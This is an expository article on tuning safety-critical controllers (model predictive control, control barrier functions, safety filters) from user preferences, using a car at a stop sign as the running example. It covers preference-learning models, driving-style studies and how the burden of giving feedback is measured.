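# Personalising safety-critical controllers from user preferences: user burden, feedback frequency and the safety of constraints

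## What a safety-critical controller is and which parts of it can be personalised

A controller is an algorithm that repeatedly reads measurements and chooses a machine's next action. Thermostats, automated insulin pumps, cars with automatic braking and powered exoskeletons all contain controllers. A controller is safety-critical when its errors can injure people or cause irreversible damage. Users want different things from these machines, and personalisation means changing the controller's numerical settings to suit one user, based on what that user says or does.

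In this field, "safety" means only that bad things never happen. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces this notion to the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who introduced it in 1977 for computer programs. A separate property, liveness, requires that good things eventually happen. A car that never leaves the garage is safe in this sense but useless. Most user preferences concern things outside this definition of safety, such as comfort, speed and how the ride feels.

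### A car approaching a stop sign

A car is driving at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a stop sign. Many times a second, its controller measures the car's speed and distance to the stop line, then adjusts the braking force. This loop is called feedback control. If the car slows less than expected because the road slopes downhill, the next measurement shows this and the controller brakes harder.

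A car travelling at speed v and braking at a steady deceleration a takes v²/(2a) metres to stop. At 15 m/s, a passenger who likes gentle braking at 1.5 m/s² needs the car to start braking 75 metres before the line, while one who is content with 3.75 m/s² can leave it until 30 metres. If the brakes and tyres can manage at most 7.5 m/s², the car must start braking by 15 metres. Both passengers agree that the car should stop, and the choice between 75 and 30 metres is a matter of taste, but the 15-metre limit is the same for both.

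### Planning ahead, and what a constraint adds

Model predictive control (MPC) is a common way to build such a controller. It plans a short way ahead, carries out the first step of the plan, and then plans again from the new position. In the simplest form, close to the one that Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, use for robots, the controller solves this problem at every step:

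minimise J = c(x(0), u(0)) + … + c(x(T−1), u(T−1)) + q(x(T))

subject to x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)) for t = 0, …, T−1

and g(x(0), …, x(T), u(0), …, u(T−1)) ≤ 0.

Here x(t) is the state at step t, which for the car is its distance to the line and its speed. The input u(t) is the braking or acceleration that the controller chooses. The horizon T is the number of steps in the plan. The model f predicts the next state from the present one. The running cost c scores each step, for instance as a weighted sum of harsh braking and lost time, and q scores the state at the end of the plan. The objective J is the total of these scores, which the controller minimises.

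The function g carries the safety constraint, a condition that must hold whatever the objective says. For the stop sign, g can be the number of metres by which the front bumper passes the line, so that g ≤ 0 means "not past it". (A separate piece of logic lifts the constraint once the car has stood still. Rules about order, such as "stop, then give way, then go", call for temporal logic, a formal language for conditions over time.)

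Engineers can put the stop line into this problem as a hard constraint or as a penalty, and the difference matters a great deal for personalisation. A hard constraint rules out every plan that crosses the line, however comfortable. A penalty, or soft constraint, worsens the score of a plan that crosses the line, but the optimiser can still choose that plan if it does well enough on everything else.

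A small calculation shows how that trade can go wrong. Suppose the car is 30 metres from the line at 15 m/s and will brake evenly from there. Let the cost be w times the deceleration, plus β for every metre past the line. Stopping exactly at the line takes 3.75 m/s². The first extra metre of road reduces the deceleration by about 0.125 m/s², which lowers the cost by 0.125w. With w = 8 the reduction is 1 per metre, so a penalty of β = 1.5 keeps the car behind the line. If the passenger asks for gentler braking and the software doubles w to 16, the reduction rises to 2 per metre. With β still at 1.5, the lowest-cost plan then stops the car 4.6 metres beyond the line.

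A known remedy is to make the penalty weight β large enough. *Implementation of soft-constrained MPC for Tracking using its semi-banded problem structure* (2024) uses the theory of exact penalties, under which the softened problem then has the same solution as the hard one, provided the hard one has a solution. In the calculation above, β must exceed 0.125w, so the threshold depends on the passenger's preferences, and a weight that an engineer checked for one user may fail for the next. Setting a very large β from the start can also be detrimental, according to *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control*, which also warns that the exact property may be lost when the penalty is too small.

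Penalties are useful because a hard constraint can leave the controller with no solution. If the car is travelling at 15 m/s when it first detects the sign from 10 metres away, it cannot brake hard enough to stop in time, and the problem above has no solution. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) describes this as a well-known limitation of MPC, in which the controller cannot supply an input and an auxiliary controller has to step in. Softening the constraint ensures that a solution always exists, even if it is only to brake as hard as possible and cross the line slowly.

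Xie and colleagues replace the hard constraint with the penalty −γ ln(−g), which grows without bound as a plan nears the limit, so no finite gain in comfort can outweigh the penalty for reaching it. Under mild conditions, the resulting plan stays strictly inside the constraint, and a larger γ keeps it further from the limit.

### Safe sets and safety filters

Even a hard constraint covers only the planned horizon. At 15 m/s, a half-second plan reaches 7.5 metres ahead, so the stop line would enter the plan when the car was 7.5 metres away but needed 15 metres to stop. The controller would have satisfied its constraint at every step until then. It therefore needs to keep the car within a set of states from which it can always continue to satisfy the constraint.

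Control theorists describe the safe set with a function h of the state x that is positive inside the set, zero on its boundary and negative outside, so the set consists of the states where h(x) ≥ 0. Ames and colleagues define a system as safe with respect to a set when the set is forward invariant, meaning that any state that starts in the set stays in it at all later times.

The function h is a control barrier function (CBF) if, at every state, some available input u achieves

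dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x)),

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Many papers, *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) among them, simply take a positive number α times h. The condition lets h shrink quickly while it is large, forces it to shrink more slowly near the boundary, and at the boundary forbids it to shrink at all. The boundary part goes back to work by Nagumo in the 1940s. The newer idea is to impose a condition throughout the set, so that the machine slows down before it reaches the edge.

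A safety filter enforces the CBF condition on the inputs proposed by another controller, which may have been designed without considering safety. If a proposed input already meets the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the nearest input that does.

Put the car in front of a wall, and pretend for a moment that the controller can set its speed directly. Let h be the distance d to the wall in metres. Driving at speed v makes d fall at the rate v, so the condition becomes v ≤ α·d. Suppose the proposed speed is always 8 m/s. The filter then passes on these speeds:

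| Distance to the wall | α = 0.25 per second | α = 0.5 per second | α = 1 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 m | 8 m/s | 8 m/s | 8 m/s |
| 16 m | 4 m/s | 8 m/s | 8 m/s |
| 8 m | 2 m/s | 4 m/s | 8 m/s |
| 2 m | 0.5 m/s | 1 m/s | 2 m/s |
| 0 m | 0 m/s | 0 m/s | 0 m/s |

The filter starts to slow the car 32 metres from the wall with the smallest α, and 8 metres from it with the largest. The car doesn't hit the wall in any of the columns. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter with a similar parameter, s, for machines that act in discrete steps. The filter requires h(next) ≥ (1 − s)·h(now), with s between 0 and 1. At s = 1 it only prevents the machine from leaving the safe set. At s = 0.2 a machine with 10 units of room must still have at least 8 after the next step. Changing s affects how quickly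 the machine may approach the edge of the safe set, but not the set itself.

A real car is controlled by braking rather than by setting its speed directly, which complicates the example. Braking affects the distance d only by changing the speed, so the rate of change of d doesn't depend directly on the input. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) stresses that the basic method works only when the rate of change of h depends directly on the input. One fix is to let h = d − v²/(2b), the distance left minus the distance needed to stop, where b is the strongest possible braking. At 15 m/s and 10 metres from the wall, with b = 7.5, h is −5, so the car is already outside the safe set even though it hasn't hit anything. From inside the set, full braking holds h constant, so there is always an input that meets the condition.

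That last step depends on a correct b. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, point out that a filter's optimisation can become unsolvable when the safety condition conflicts with the actuators' limits. The model f matters just as much. Taylor, Singletary and colleagues (2019), in *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions*, changed the mass and electrical parameters of a simulated Segway by up to 15% without updating the filter's model, and the filter failed to keep the Segway safe. The CBF condition gives some protection, because a controller that meets it also steers the system back if noise pushes it slightly outside the set. When the hazard is a wall, this only helps if the edge of the set lies some distance in front of the wall.

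### Objective, margin, constraint

A user's preferences can change a controller like this in three places, and each puts more at stake than the one before.

The objective is the least risky part to personalise. A passenger who wants early, gentle braking gets a larger weight on deceleration, and one in a hurry gets a larger weight on time. If the stop line is a hard constraint, the model is accurate and the problem has a solution, then every choice of weights yields a plan that stops at the line, and a badly learned preference only makes the ride unpleasant. This no longer holds if crossing the line only incurs a finite penalty, as the 4.6-metre overshoot showed.

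The caution of the safety layer can also be personalised. This may be a safety margin, which is extra distance from the constraint's boundary, or a parameter such as α or s that determines how early the filter intervenes. Changing the margin doesn't move the stop line, but it does change how much model error the controller can absorb. Suppose the filter assumes braking of 7.5 m/s² and the wet road allows only 6. Stopping from 15 m/s then takes 18.75 metres instead of 15. If the driver has reduced the margin to zero, the filter waits until the last 15 metres and the car stops 3.75 metres past the line, whereas with a 5-metre margin it would stop 1.25 metres before it. On a dry road, the driver would notice no difference in safety between the two settings, so the margin is hard to judge from experience.

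There is still a good case for letting users adjust a safety-critical controller. *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control* (Cosner, Tucker and colleagues, 2021) notes that when engineers design each part of a robot for its own worst case, the assembled robot becomes extremely cautious and performs badly. In practice, according to the paper, engineers give up some of the theoretical guarantee and tune the robustness settings by judgement. Since these settings already depend on someone's judgement, it is reasonable to consider the user's.

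The last part that can be personalised is the constraint itself, such as whether the car must stop at all or where the line lies. Xie and colleagues have an understandable reason for doing this. Some diners feel secure with a serving robot a foot or two away and others want it to keep its distance, so no engineer can specify one correct boundary, and their robot learns it from the user's corrections. When the objective is wrong, the constraint still holds, and when the margin is thin, it holds as long as the model is good. But if the constraint is wrong, the controller will do the harmful thing while satisfying it, and there is no further safeguard to catch the mistake.

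*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes a real case of this at stop signs. A "rolling stop" function let cars go through all-way-stop intersections at up to 5.6 mph (2.5 m/s) without fully stopping. Drivers had to enable it in their profile settings, and it worked only if, among other conditions, the car detected no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, visibility was sufficient and every road into the junction had a limit of 30 mph or less. Tesla introduced the function in October 2020 and decided in January 2022, after two meetings with the regulator, to disable it on the 53,822 cars affected. The company knew of no collisions or injuries. But, as the motoring site The Drive noted, the conditions assume that the car recognises everything around it correctly, and a full stop gives protection when it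 fails to do so. That protection is also largely for other people, who had no say in the driver's settings.

Products don't separate objective, margin and constraint as neatly as the equations do. According to CarExpert, the "Assertive" profile, which allowed rolling stops, also followed other cars more closely and changed lanes more often, so one menu choice altered all three. Tesla has since moved to speed profiles. The owner's manual, Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, lists five, from "Sloth", which drives under the speed limit, to "Mad Max", the fastest. It says the profiles consider posted limits alongside the speed of surrounding traffic and other data, which sounds more like a penalty than a hard constraint, although the manual doesn't describe the underlying mathematics. In October 2025, Reuters' *US agency asks Tesla about 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode* reported that the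 regulator was seeking information about "Mad Max", which some drivers said could exceed posted limits.

Choosing from a menu with five entries takes a driver very little effort. Fitting a controller more closely to a user's preferences takes more answers, and people give feedback far more slowly than controllers issue commands. The electric motor on which Wabersich and colleagues tested their filter gets a new command every 150 microseconds, while a passenger needs at least one whole approach to a stop sign to form an opinion about the braking. Designers therefore need to know how much they must ask of users, how often they must ask it, and what they can still guarantee once the answers have changed the controller.

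## How ratings, comparisons and corrections are turned into a controller setting

A passenger who finds the braking too harsh usually knows little more than that, but the controller needs a number, such as a deceleration of 1.5 or 2.5 m/s², or a weight of 8 or 16 on harsh braking. Researchers use what the user says or does to estimate a utility, a hidden score for how much that user likes a given setting or behaviour. They then pick the setting with the highest estimated utility. How accurate the estimate can be depends first on the kind of feedback.

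### Seven kinds of feedback

The table shows how a passenger could give each kind of feedback about a car's approach to a stop sign.

| Feedback | Example | What it reveals | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire value | Before the first ride she ticks "moderate braking" | A starting value, for very little effort | Whether she will like it once she feels it |
| Rating | After a stop she gives the braking 5 out of 7 | Roughly how good the stop was | What a 5 means, which can differ between people and from week to week |
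| Ordinal label | She calls the stop "unsafe" | Which side of a line the stop falls on | How far it is from the line |
| Pairwise comparison | She feels two stops and prefers the second | Their order | How much better the second was, and whether either was any good |
| Directional correction | She presses "earlier" during the approach | Which way to change the braking | How far to change it |
| Demonstration | She drives up to the sign herself | A complete behaviour, with every number filled in | Whether she wants a machine to drive her that way |
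| Free speech | "You braked so late I thought you hadn't seen the sign" | Her reason, and problems nobody thought to ask about | The numbers, which software has to guess from the words |

Some methods recover part of the information that a plain answer leaves out. In *Efficient preference learning with pairwise continuous observations and Gaussian Processes*, the user compares two options and indicates on a bounded scale how strongly she prefers one. The paper's demonstration used synthetic data, so it doesn't show how reliably people can report the strength of a preference.

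Other methods combine several kinds of feedback. In *MAVERIC* (Schrum, Sumner and colleagues, 2023), 30 people first drove in a simulator. A neural network learned to describe each person's driving style with three numbers, and to use them to predict speed, following distance and when to change lane. The participants also filled in a questionnaire about aggressive driving, and the network learned to predict their scores from the same three numbers. The software could then work out how to shift the numbers for a calmer or bolder ride. The designers had conventional controllers carry out the predicted speed and distance so that they could enforce safety limits there, whatever the network outputs.

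### From one answer to a probability

People don't always answer consistently. A passenger may prefer stop A to stop B on Monday and say the opposite on Tuesday, especially if she likes them about equally. The Bradley–Terry model makes the probability of each answer depend on the difference in utility:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))/c)).

Here u is the utility and c is the noise unit, which sets how large a difference in utility must be to show reliably in the answers. If A is better by one noise unit, the exponential is e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37 and the probability is 1/1.37, or 73%. The probability is 50% with no difference, 88% with two units and 95% with three.

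*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the formula to Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1928 in work on chess. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. An older alternative, the Thurstone–Mosteller model, uses the cumulative normal curve instead of the logistic curve. The two models usually give very similar results, so a designer loses little by choosing whichever is easier to compute.

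Only the difference between the utilities enters the formula. Adding 10 to both changes nothing, so comparisons can't show whether the passenger enjoyed both stops or merely disliked one of them less. The strength of her preference can be estimated only if her answers are inconsistent. If she picks A 73 times out of 100, the difference is about one noise unit, but if she picks A every time, it could be five units or fifty. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) explains that when someone never makes a mistake, any stretching of the utility scale that keeps the order fits the answers equally well.

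The model also lets a designer predict comparisons the user hasn't made. A difference of one noise unit corresponds to odds of 2.7 to 1. If the user prefers A to B and B to C, each at those odds, the model multiplies them to get odds of 7.4 to 1 that the user prefers A to C, a probability of 88%. This reduces the number of questions needed, as long as the user's preferences fit on a single scale.

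### Estimating the utility of every setting

A controller may have hundreds of possible settings, more than any passenger will try. Many researchers therefore use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and an uncertainty for every setting, including untried ones. In *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Chu and Ghahramani (2005) showed how to fit this model to comparisons, and Cosner and colleagues use a version of their method to tune a walking robot.

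For example, a car might have three braking settings: gentle at 1.5 m/s², medium at 2.5 and firm at 3.5. From 15 m/s, it starts braking 75, 45 and 32 metres before the line, respectively. The passenger has answered that she prefers gentle to medium, and medium to firm, but she has never compared gentle with firm.

The calculation starts from a prior, which is what the designer assumes before hearing any answers. Here every utility has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, measured in noise units. The designer also assumes that similar settings have similar utilities. A common choice sets the correlation between the utilities of two settings to exp(−d²/(2ℓ²)), where d is the distance between the settings and ℓ is a length scale that the designer chooses or fits to the data. With ℓ = 1 m/s², the correlation is 0.61 between neighbouring settings and 0.14 between gentle and firm.

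The next step is to calculate the likelihood, which is the probability that the passenger would give exactly these answers if she had a given set of utilities. It is the product of the Bradley–Terry probabilities of her answers. Utilities of 1, 0 and −1 for gentle, medium and firm give 0.73 × 0.73 = 0.53. Equal utilities give 0.25, and reversing the order gives 0.07.

Bayes' rule multiplies prior and likelihood to give the posterior, the updated belief about the utilities. The product isn't a normal distribution and has no convenient formula, so the software approximates it. It first finds the most probable utilities by minimising

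S(u) = −ln(likelihood) + ½ uᵀΣ⁻¹u,

where u is the list of utilities and Σ is the table of prior variances and correlations. The first term rewards agreement with the answers and the second penalises utilities that the prior considers implausible. Chu and Ghahramani proved that in their version, which uses the normal curve, this function is convex, so a search can't get stuck in a false minimum. The software then places a normal distribution at the minimum and matches its width to the curvature of S there. Statisticians call this the Laplace approximation. For the two answers about braking, it gives:

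| | Before the answers | After the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 0 ± 1 | 0.36 ± 0.96 |
| Medium | 0 ± 1 | 0 ± 0.97 |
| Firm | 0 ± 1 | −0.36 ± 0.96 |
| Gentle minus firm | 0 ± 1.32 | 0.71 ± 1.20 |

The controller would now brake gently. Under the model, the probability that she actually prefers gentle to firm braking is 72%, although she never compared them. The probability that she prefers gentle to medium, which she did compare, is only 67%, because neighbouring settings are likely to feel similar under the prior and a single answer could be a mistake. The uncertainty about each setting's utility has hardly shrunk, since her answers were only about differences between settings.

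More answers make the estimate of a user's preferences more certain. Benavoli and Azzimonti simulate a person called Alice, whose favourite room temperature depends on whether she is exercising, working or relaxing, so her utility has three peaks between 10 and 25 °C. After 19 comparisons, the model gives no clear prediction of whether she prefers 20 °C to 18 °C. After 40, it predicts with near certainty that she does, though she never compared that pair. Algorithms can use the remaining uncertainty to choose the next question.

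### Labels and their threshold

Ordinal labels need a second likelihood. Cosner and colleagues use two categories, "unsafe" and "safe", separated by a threshold β on the utility scale:

P("unsafe") = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β − u)/c₀)), and P("safe") = 1 − P("unsafe"),

where c₀ is the noise unit for labels. A setting exactly at the threshold gets either label half the time. A setting two noise units below it gets the label "unsafe" 88% of the time, which means that the user calls it "safe" in the other 12%. One "safe" label is therefore weak evidence. The threshold approach for Gaussian processes goes back to *Gaussian Processes for Ordinal Regression* (Chu and Ghahramani, 2005), and a designer who wants more categories, such as "bad", "acceptable" and "good", adds more thresholds.

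Cosner and colleagues multiply the label likelihood by the comparison likelihood and fit one utility to both. Because β has a fixed place on the utility scale, a "safe" label raises a setting's estimated utility, not just its rank among the others. Comparisons alone can't do this. But the designers set β and the noise units in advance, so the label's influence depends partly on their guess about how the user judges settings.

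Using a single utility also puts liking and safety on one scale, which only works if a user ranks every unsafe setting below every safe one. A user who enjoys hard, late braking but admits that it is dangerous breaks this assumption. Her comparisons raise the estimated utility of late braking while her safety labels lower it, and the result is a compromise that matches neither her taste nor her judgement of the risk. The labels also record perceived safety, which may have little to do with how close the car came to a collision.

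### Learning an MPC objective from whole trajectories

The braking example assigned a utility to each setting. *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences* (Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues, 2025) instead assigns one to each trajectory, the full record of a system's states and inputs over a period of time. The user would say which of two trajectories is better without knowing the weights that produced them.

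Their method gives every trajectory T a score σ(T; θ), where θ is the list of adjustable weights and a lower score is better. The probability that the user prefers trajectory 1 to trajectory 2 is the Bradley–Terry formula with the sign turned round:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(σ(T₁; θ) − σ(T₂; θ))).

An optimiser adjusts θ until these probabilities match the recorded answers as well as possible, with a small penalty on large weights. The learned σ then becomes the objective J of a model predictive controller, which works because σ scores one trajectory at a time. An ordinary classifier that compares two trajectories and predicts which is preferred might match the answers just as well, but it would not produce a score for the controller to minimise.

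Learning changes only the objective, the least risky part of the MPC problem to personalise. The rest, including the system model and the limits on states and inputs, stays as the engineers wrote it. But according to the paper, the system is not guaranteed to settle at its target with an arbitrary learned σ, such as a neural network.

Krupa and colleagues tested the method in simulation on three objects joined by springs. The controller pushes on the two outer objects, with a force of at most 1 in either direction, to bring all three to rest. No people took part. Instead, the researchers generated preferences with a formula that always favoured the trajectory with the lower value of a hidden quadratic cost, a weighted sum of squared positions, speeds and forces. The training pairs came from 50 trajectories. The learned score was also quadratic, so it could in principle match the hidden cost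 perfectly.

| Comparisons used | Correct predictions on 500 test pairs | Average cost of the resulting control |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 82.6% | 1.83 |
| 20 | 92.0% | 1.36 |
| 60 | 94.8% | 1.11 |
| 100 | 95.0% | 1.23 |
| 400 | 99.4% | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 1.01 |

The last column uses the hidden cost, scaled so that a controller with the true weights scores 1. Random weights already predict 82.6% of the answers, so 92% after 20 comparisons is less impressive than it sounds. The test accuracies are also somewhat inflated, because for each row Krupa and colleagues trained 20 versions and kept the one that did best on the test pairs.

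A second experiment showed more clearly that predicting answers well doesn't guarantee good control. The formula ranked trajectories by how soon they settled and broke ties in favour of smaller forces. A quadratic score can only approximate that ranking. After 20 comparisons, the score predicted 90.6% of the test answers, yet the controller typically took 16 time steps to settle, against 10 with random weights. After 1,000 comparisons, the accuracy was 94.2% and the typical settling time was 8 steps.

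For this experiment, Krupa and colleagues removed the limit on the forces so the controller could settle faster. With the objective learned from 1,000 comparisons, the peak force averaged 2.38, more than twice the old limit of 1, compared with 0.52 with random weights. The training data included a preference for smaller forces, but it was too weak to keep them below 1. A designer who needs a limit has to write it into the problem as a constraint rather than rely on learned preferences.

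### When the answers break the model

Real people's answers are less predictable than a formula's. In *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues showed eight participants 50 pairs of simulated approaches to a stop sign. They fitted several models to 35 of each person's answers and used them to predict the other 15. A Bradley–Terry model predicted 75.7% correctly on average, and 88.4% in a second scenario with a pedestrian on a crossing.

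The researchers also asked the stop-sign questions twice, and every method was less accurate for participants who answered less consistently. No model could eliminate all of this error. If someone repeats her earlier answer only 80% of the time, and her mistakes are random, about 11% of her individual answers are mistakes. Even a model that matched her utility exactly would then predict only about 89% of her answers.

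The Bradley–Terry model accounts for random slips but not for other kinds of inconsistency. Suppose the passenger who preferred gentle to medium and medium to firm now says that she prefers firm to gentle. Her answers form a circle, so no utility function can reproduce all three. From these answers, the Gaussian-process model returns estimates of exactly zero for all three settings. The uncertainty about the difference between gentle and firm also falls, from an initial 1.32 to 1.02, so the estimate that she has no preference becomes more certain even though she may have a strong one.

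Circles like this can arise when a person weighs several things at once. In Benavoli and Azzimonti's example, Alice judges a temperature by one utility for relaxing and another for exercise. A passenger might likewise think of comfort in one comparison and of the car behind her in the next. Recording the circumstances with each answer or fitting several utilities can address this, but both require more data.

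Comparisons are less reliable when the options differ only slightly. A passenger may feel no difference between braking at 1.5 and 1.8 m/s², or between 1.8 and 2.1, yet easily tell 1.5 from 2.1. Benavoli and Azzimonti describe a model by the psychologist Duncan Luce in which a person states a preference only if the utilities differ by more than a threshold δ, the just noticeable difference, and otherwise reports that she can't tell. If the software forces her to choose, it collects guesses. Karagulle and colleagues avoided most such cases by showing only pairs that differed by more than a set amount. This was sensible, but it probably made their accuracy figures higher than they would be for fine adjustments.

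Multiplying the probabilities of separate answers assumes that their errors are independent. If a passenger has no preference and answers the same question five times, independent guesses would all agree only one time in 16. If she remembers her first answer and repeats it, they agree every time, and the model counts one guess as five pieces of evidence. A habit of choosing whichever ride came last has a similar effect. Randomising the order stops this habit from always favouring the same setting, but the answers still contain less information than independent answers would.

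### Driving style and the trouble with demonstrations

All of these models also assume that the user's feedback reflects what she wants. Demonstrations seem most likely to meet this assumption, because she shows the machine exactly what to do. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2017) tested whether they do.

Fifteen students drove a simulator through 14 traffic situations, such as changing lane behind a slow car and turning at a junction. They later returned as passengers and experienced four driving styles in some of the same situations: their own recorded driving, another participant's driving, an aggressive style and a defensive style. The researchers didn't tell participants that one of the styles was their own, and they changed the scenery and smoothed the recordings so that participants wouldn't recognise their own quirks. Participants rated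 each style from 1 to 7 for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving.

Nine of the 15 participants preferred a driving style other than their own in at least one situation. Overall, the preferred style was significantly more defensive than the participant's own (p = 0.012). Basu and colleagues measured defensiveness with a score built from quantities such as following distance, braking distance and speed in turns.

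In each situation, 80 to 93% of participants preferred the driving style they considered closest to their own, and the correlation between preferred and perceived style was 0.86. But 46 to 67% failed to identify their actual style. One participant said that her own recorded driving left more room than she would have. The correlation between perceived and actual style was 0.40, which the paper describes as little, although it is not negligible.

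The study is small, and its main result is less solid than the p-value suggests. The statistical test treated about 60 choices by 15 people as separate data points, although choices by the same person aren't independent. When Basu and colleagues looked at the four test situations one by one, the difference was significant in only two. In one of the others, participants on average preferred more aggressive driving than their own, because several of them had driven more cautiously than any car on offer. The simulator, a projection screen with a steering wheel, didn't move, so participants couldn't feel the braking. They had only four styles to choose from, so the study could show that they preferred another style to their own, but not which style they would have liked best.

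Later studies mostly found a preference in the same direction. In *From Manual to Automated Driving*, Saljoqi, Orsini and colleagues (2025) let drivers choose among three following distances for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set gap to the car in front. They generally chose a larger gap than they kept when driving themselves. The simulator study *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024) examined how a car positions itself in its lane. Most participants preferred a passive style that adapts to oncoming traffic, and only some wanted the car to mirror their own driving. Schrum and colleagues found that people's preference for a style like their own depended on their personality, how similar the car's driving seemed to theirs and how fast they drove.

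The study closest to a replication is Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026), *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, from the German Aerospace Center, which used a real car cabin on a moving platform. Fourteen participants drove a motorway route themselves, then rode along it in automated mode and adjusted the car's behaviour on a touchscreen until they were satisfied. They settled on automated driving that was slower and smoother than their own, stayed nearer the middle of the lane and left longer gaps.

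Part of that contrast may not reflect preference. An automated controller holds its lane and speed more steadily than a human driver, whatever the passenger asks for, and participants couldn't adjust lane position. The longer following distances are better evidence of preference because participants set them themselves, and they match what Saljoqi and colleagues found.

A demonstration is still a way to get a complete first guess at a setting with little effort, but it is not enough on its own. For most of the people in these studies, a car that copied their driving would follow the car ahead more closely than they wanted, so they would need another way to adjust the setting, such as a comparison or a correction.

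## User burden: what giving feedback costs and how it is measured

User burden is the total demand that making comparisons and corrections places on the user. It includes time and the mental effort of noticing a difference between two settings, remembering the first and deciding which was better. Exoskeletons add physical effort, because the wearer has to walk in a setting before she can judge it. Fatigue builds up over a session. She also has to put up with some settings she dislikes, because the software can't predict which ones those are until she has tried them or something similar.

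Researchers can measure burden by timing the session, counting the questions, asking people how hard the task was, recording how many drop out, or repeating a question later to see whether the answer changes. These measures sometimes disagree. If a bored user starts answering at random, her session will be short, and only repeated questions will reveal the problem. A passenger who rates the stops on her daily commute spends hardly any extra time, but she has to pay attention to the braking when she would rather read.

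### The NASA-TLX questionnaire

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Hart and Staveland developed in 1988, is a common way to ask people how hard a task was. People rate the task's mental, physical and temporal demand (time pressure), and their own performance, effort and frustration. The full version averages the six ratings, weighting each by how much it matters to the person. Many researchers skip the weighting and use the plain average, or raw TLX. *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025) mentions evidence that the weights add little, but also a warning that a total score can obscure what made the task hard.

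The performance scale is easy to misread. In *Just Like This* (2026), a study of graphics software, all six sliders run from 0 to 100. On the performance slider, 0 means perfect and 100 means failed, so a higher number means a heavier load on every slider. Someone who does the task perfectly and gives 20 on each of the other five scales has a raw TLX of 17. If she mistakes the performance slider for an ordinary mark out of 100 and sets it to 100, her score doubles to 33. *EgoAsk* (2026), a study of teaching household robots about people's belongings, instead lets people rate their success from 1 to 7 and reverses the number afterwards.

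A low overall workload score can hide how much effort giving feedback takes. In *Vibrotactile Preference Learning*, Zhang, Dao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 people to compare 40 pairs of vibrations from a game controller. The average workload was low, at 3.71 on a scale from 0 to 20. Frustration averaged only 1.62, but effort averaged 7.69 with a standard deviation of 6.49, so some participants evidently found the comparisons quite an effort.

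The six scales can also miss things that matter for a particular machine. *Just Like This* adds a question about tired arms and hands, because the NASA-TLX physical scale is worded for the whole body. The same gap could matter for someone with weak arms who has to press a button after every trial. *EgoAsk* adds questions about being interrupted, monitoring gaps in what the robot has learned, and reconstructing the context of a question. Answers to the three questions on context did not agree well with one another, so the researchers analysed them separately.

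### Why counting questions isn't enough

The number of questions can be a misleading measure of burden, though it is easy to compare between studies. In *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*, Baek, Park and Kim (2026) had six people walk in an ankle exoskeleton at three speeds and try 101 settings at each. Wearers rated each setting as unacceptable, ambiguous or acceptable and, from the second setting on, compared it with the previous one. Each wearer therefore gave 603 answers but walked for only 303 periods, so Baek and colleagues count exposures (settings tried) rather than answers.

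In Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri (2025), *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences*, eight people each made only 12 comparisons, but each comparison meant walking in two settings, so the 12 answers required 24 exposures. Comparing each setting with the one before it would have produced 23 answers from the same walking, but a stumble during one exposure could then have spoiled two answers. Participants walked for 20 seconds in the first setting, 5 seconds without assistance and 20 seconds in the second. The researchers chose these times in a pilot study so that people wouldn't tire, or forget the first setting before they had felt the second.

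Physical effort adds up quickly when a user needs settings for several conditions. In *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), five healthy people wearing a hip exoskeleton made 20 comparisons, followed by a short validation. Each round took 20.6 minutes on average, and they completed one at each of three walking speeds, for a total of about an hour. The researchers gave them a 5-minute break after every 15 minutes of walking and kept each day's session under two hours.

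A user can also spend a lot of effort without answering any questions. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave 11 people a thumbstick to adjust four timings of a hip exoskeleton until they were satisfied. They took 10.9 minutes on average, and each tried between 16 and 111 settings.

The table lists these studies alongside Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, in which people with paralysis compared videos of an assistive robot.

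| Study | What users judged | Amount of feedback | Total time | Time for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramella and colleagues | Hip exoskeleton | 12 comparisons | 9 min, plus answering | 45 s, plus answering |
| Liu and colleagues | Hip exoskeleton | 20 comparisons, plus validation | 20.6 min | About 50 s |
| Schäfer and colleagues | Hip exoskeleton | No questions; median of 30.5 settings tried | 10.9 min | 18.7 s per setting |
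| Zhang and colleagues | Vibrations | 40 comparisons | 12 min 43 s | 19 s |
| Shankar and colleagues | Videos of a robot | About 41 comparisons | 30 min, then stopped | 44 s |

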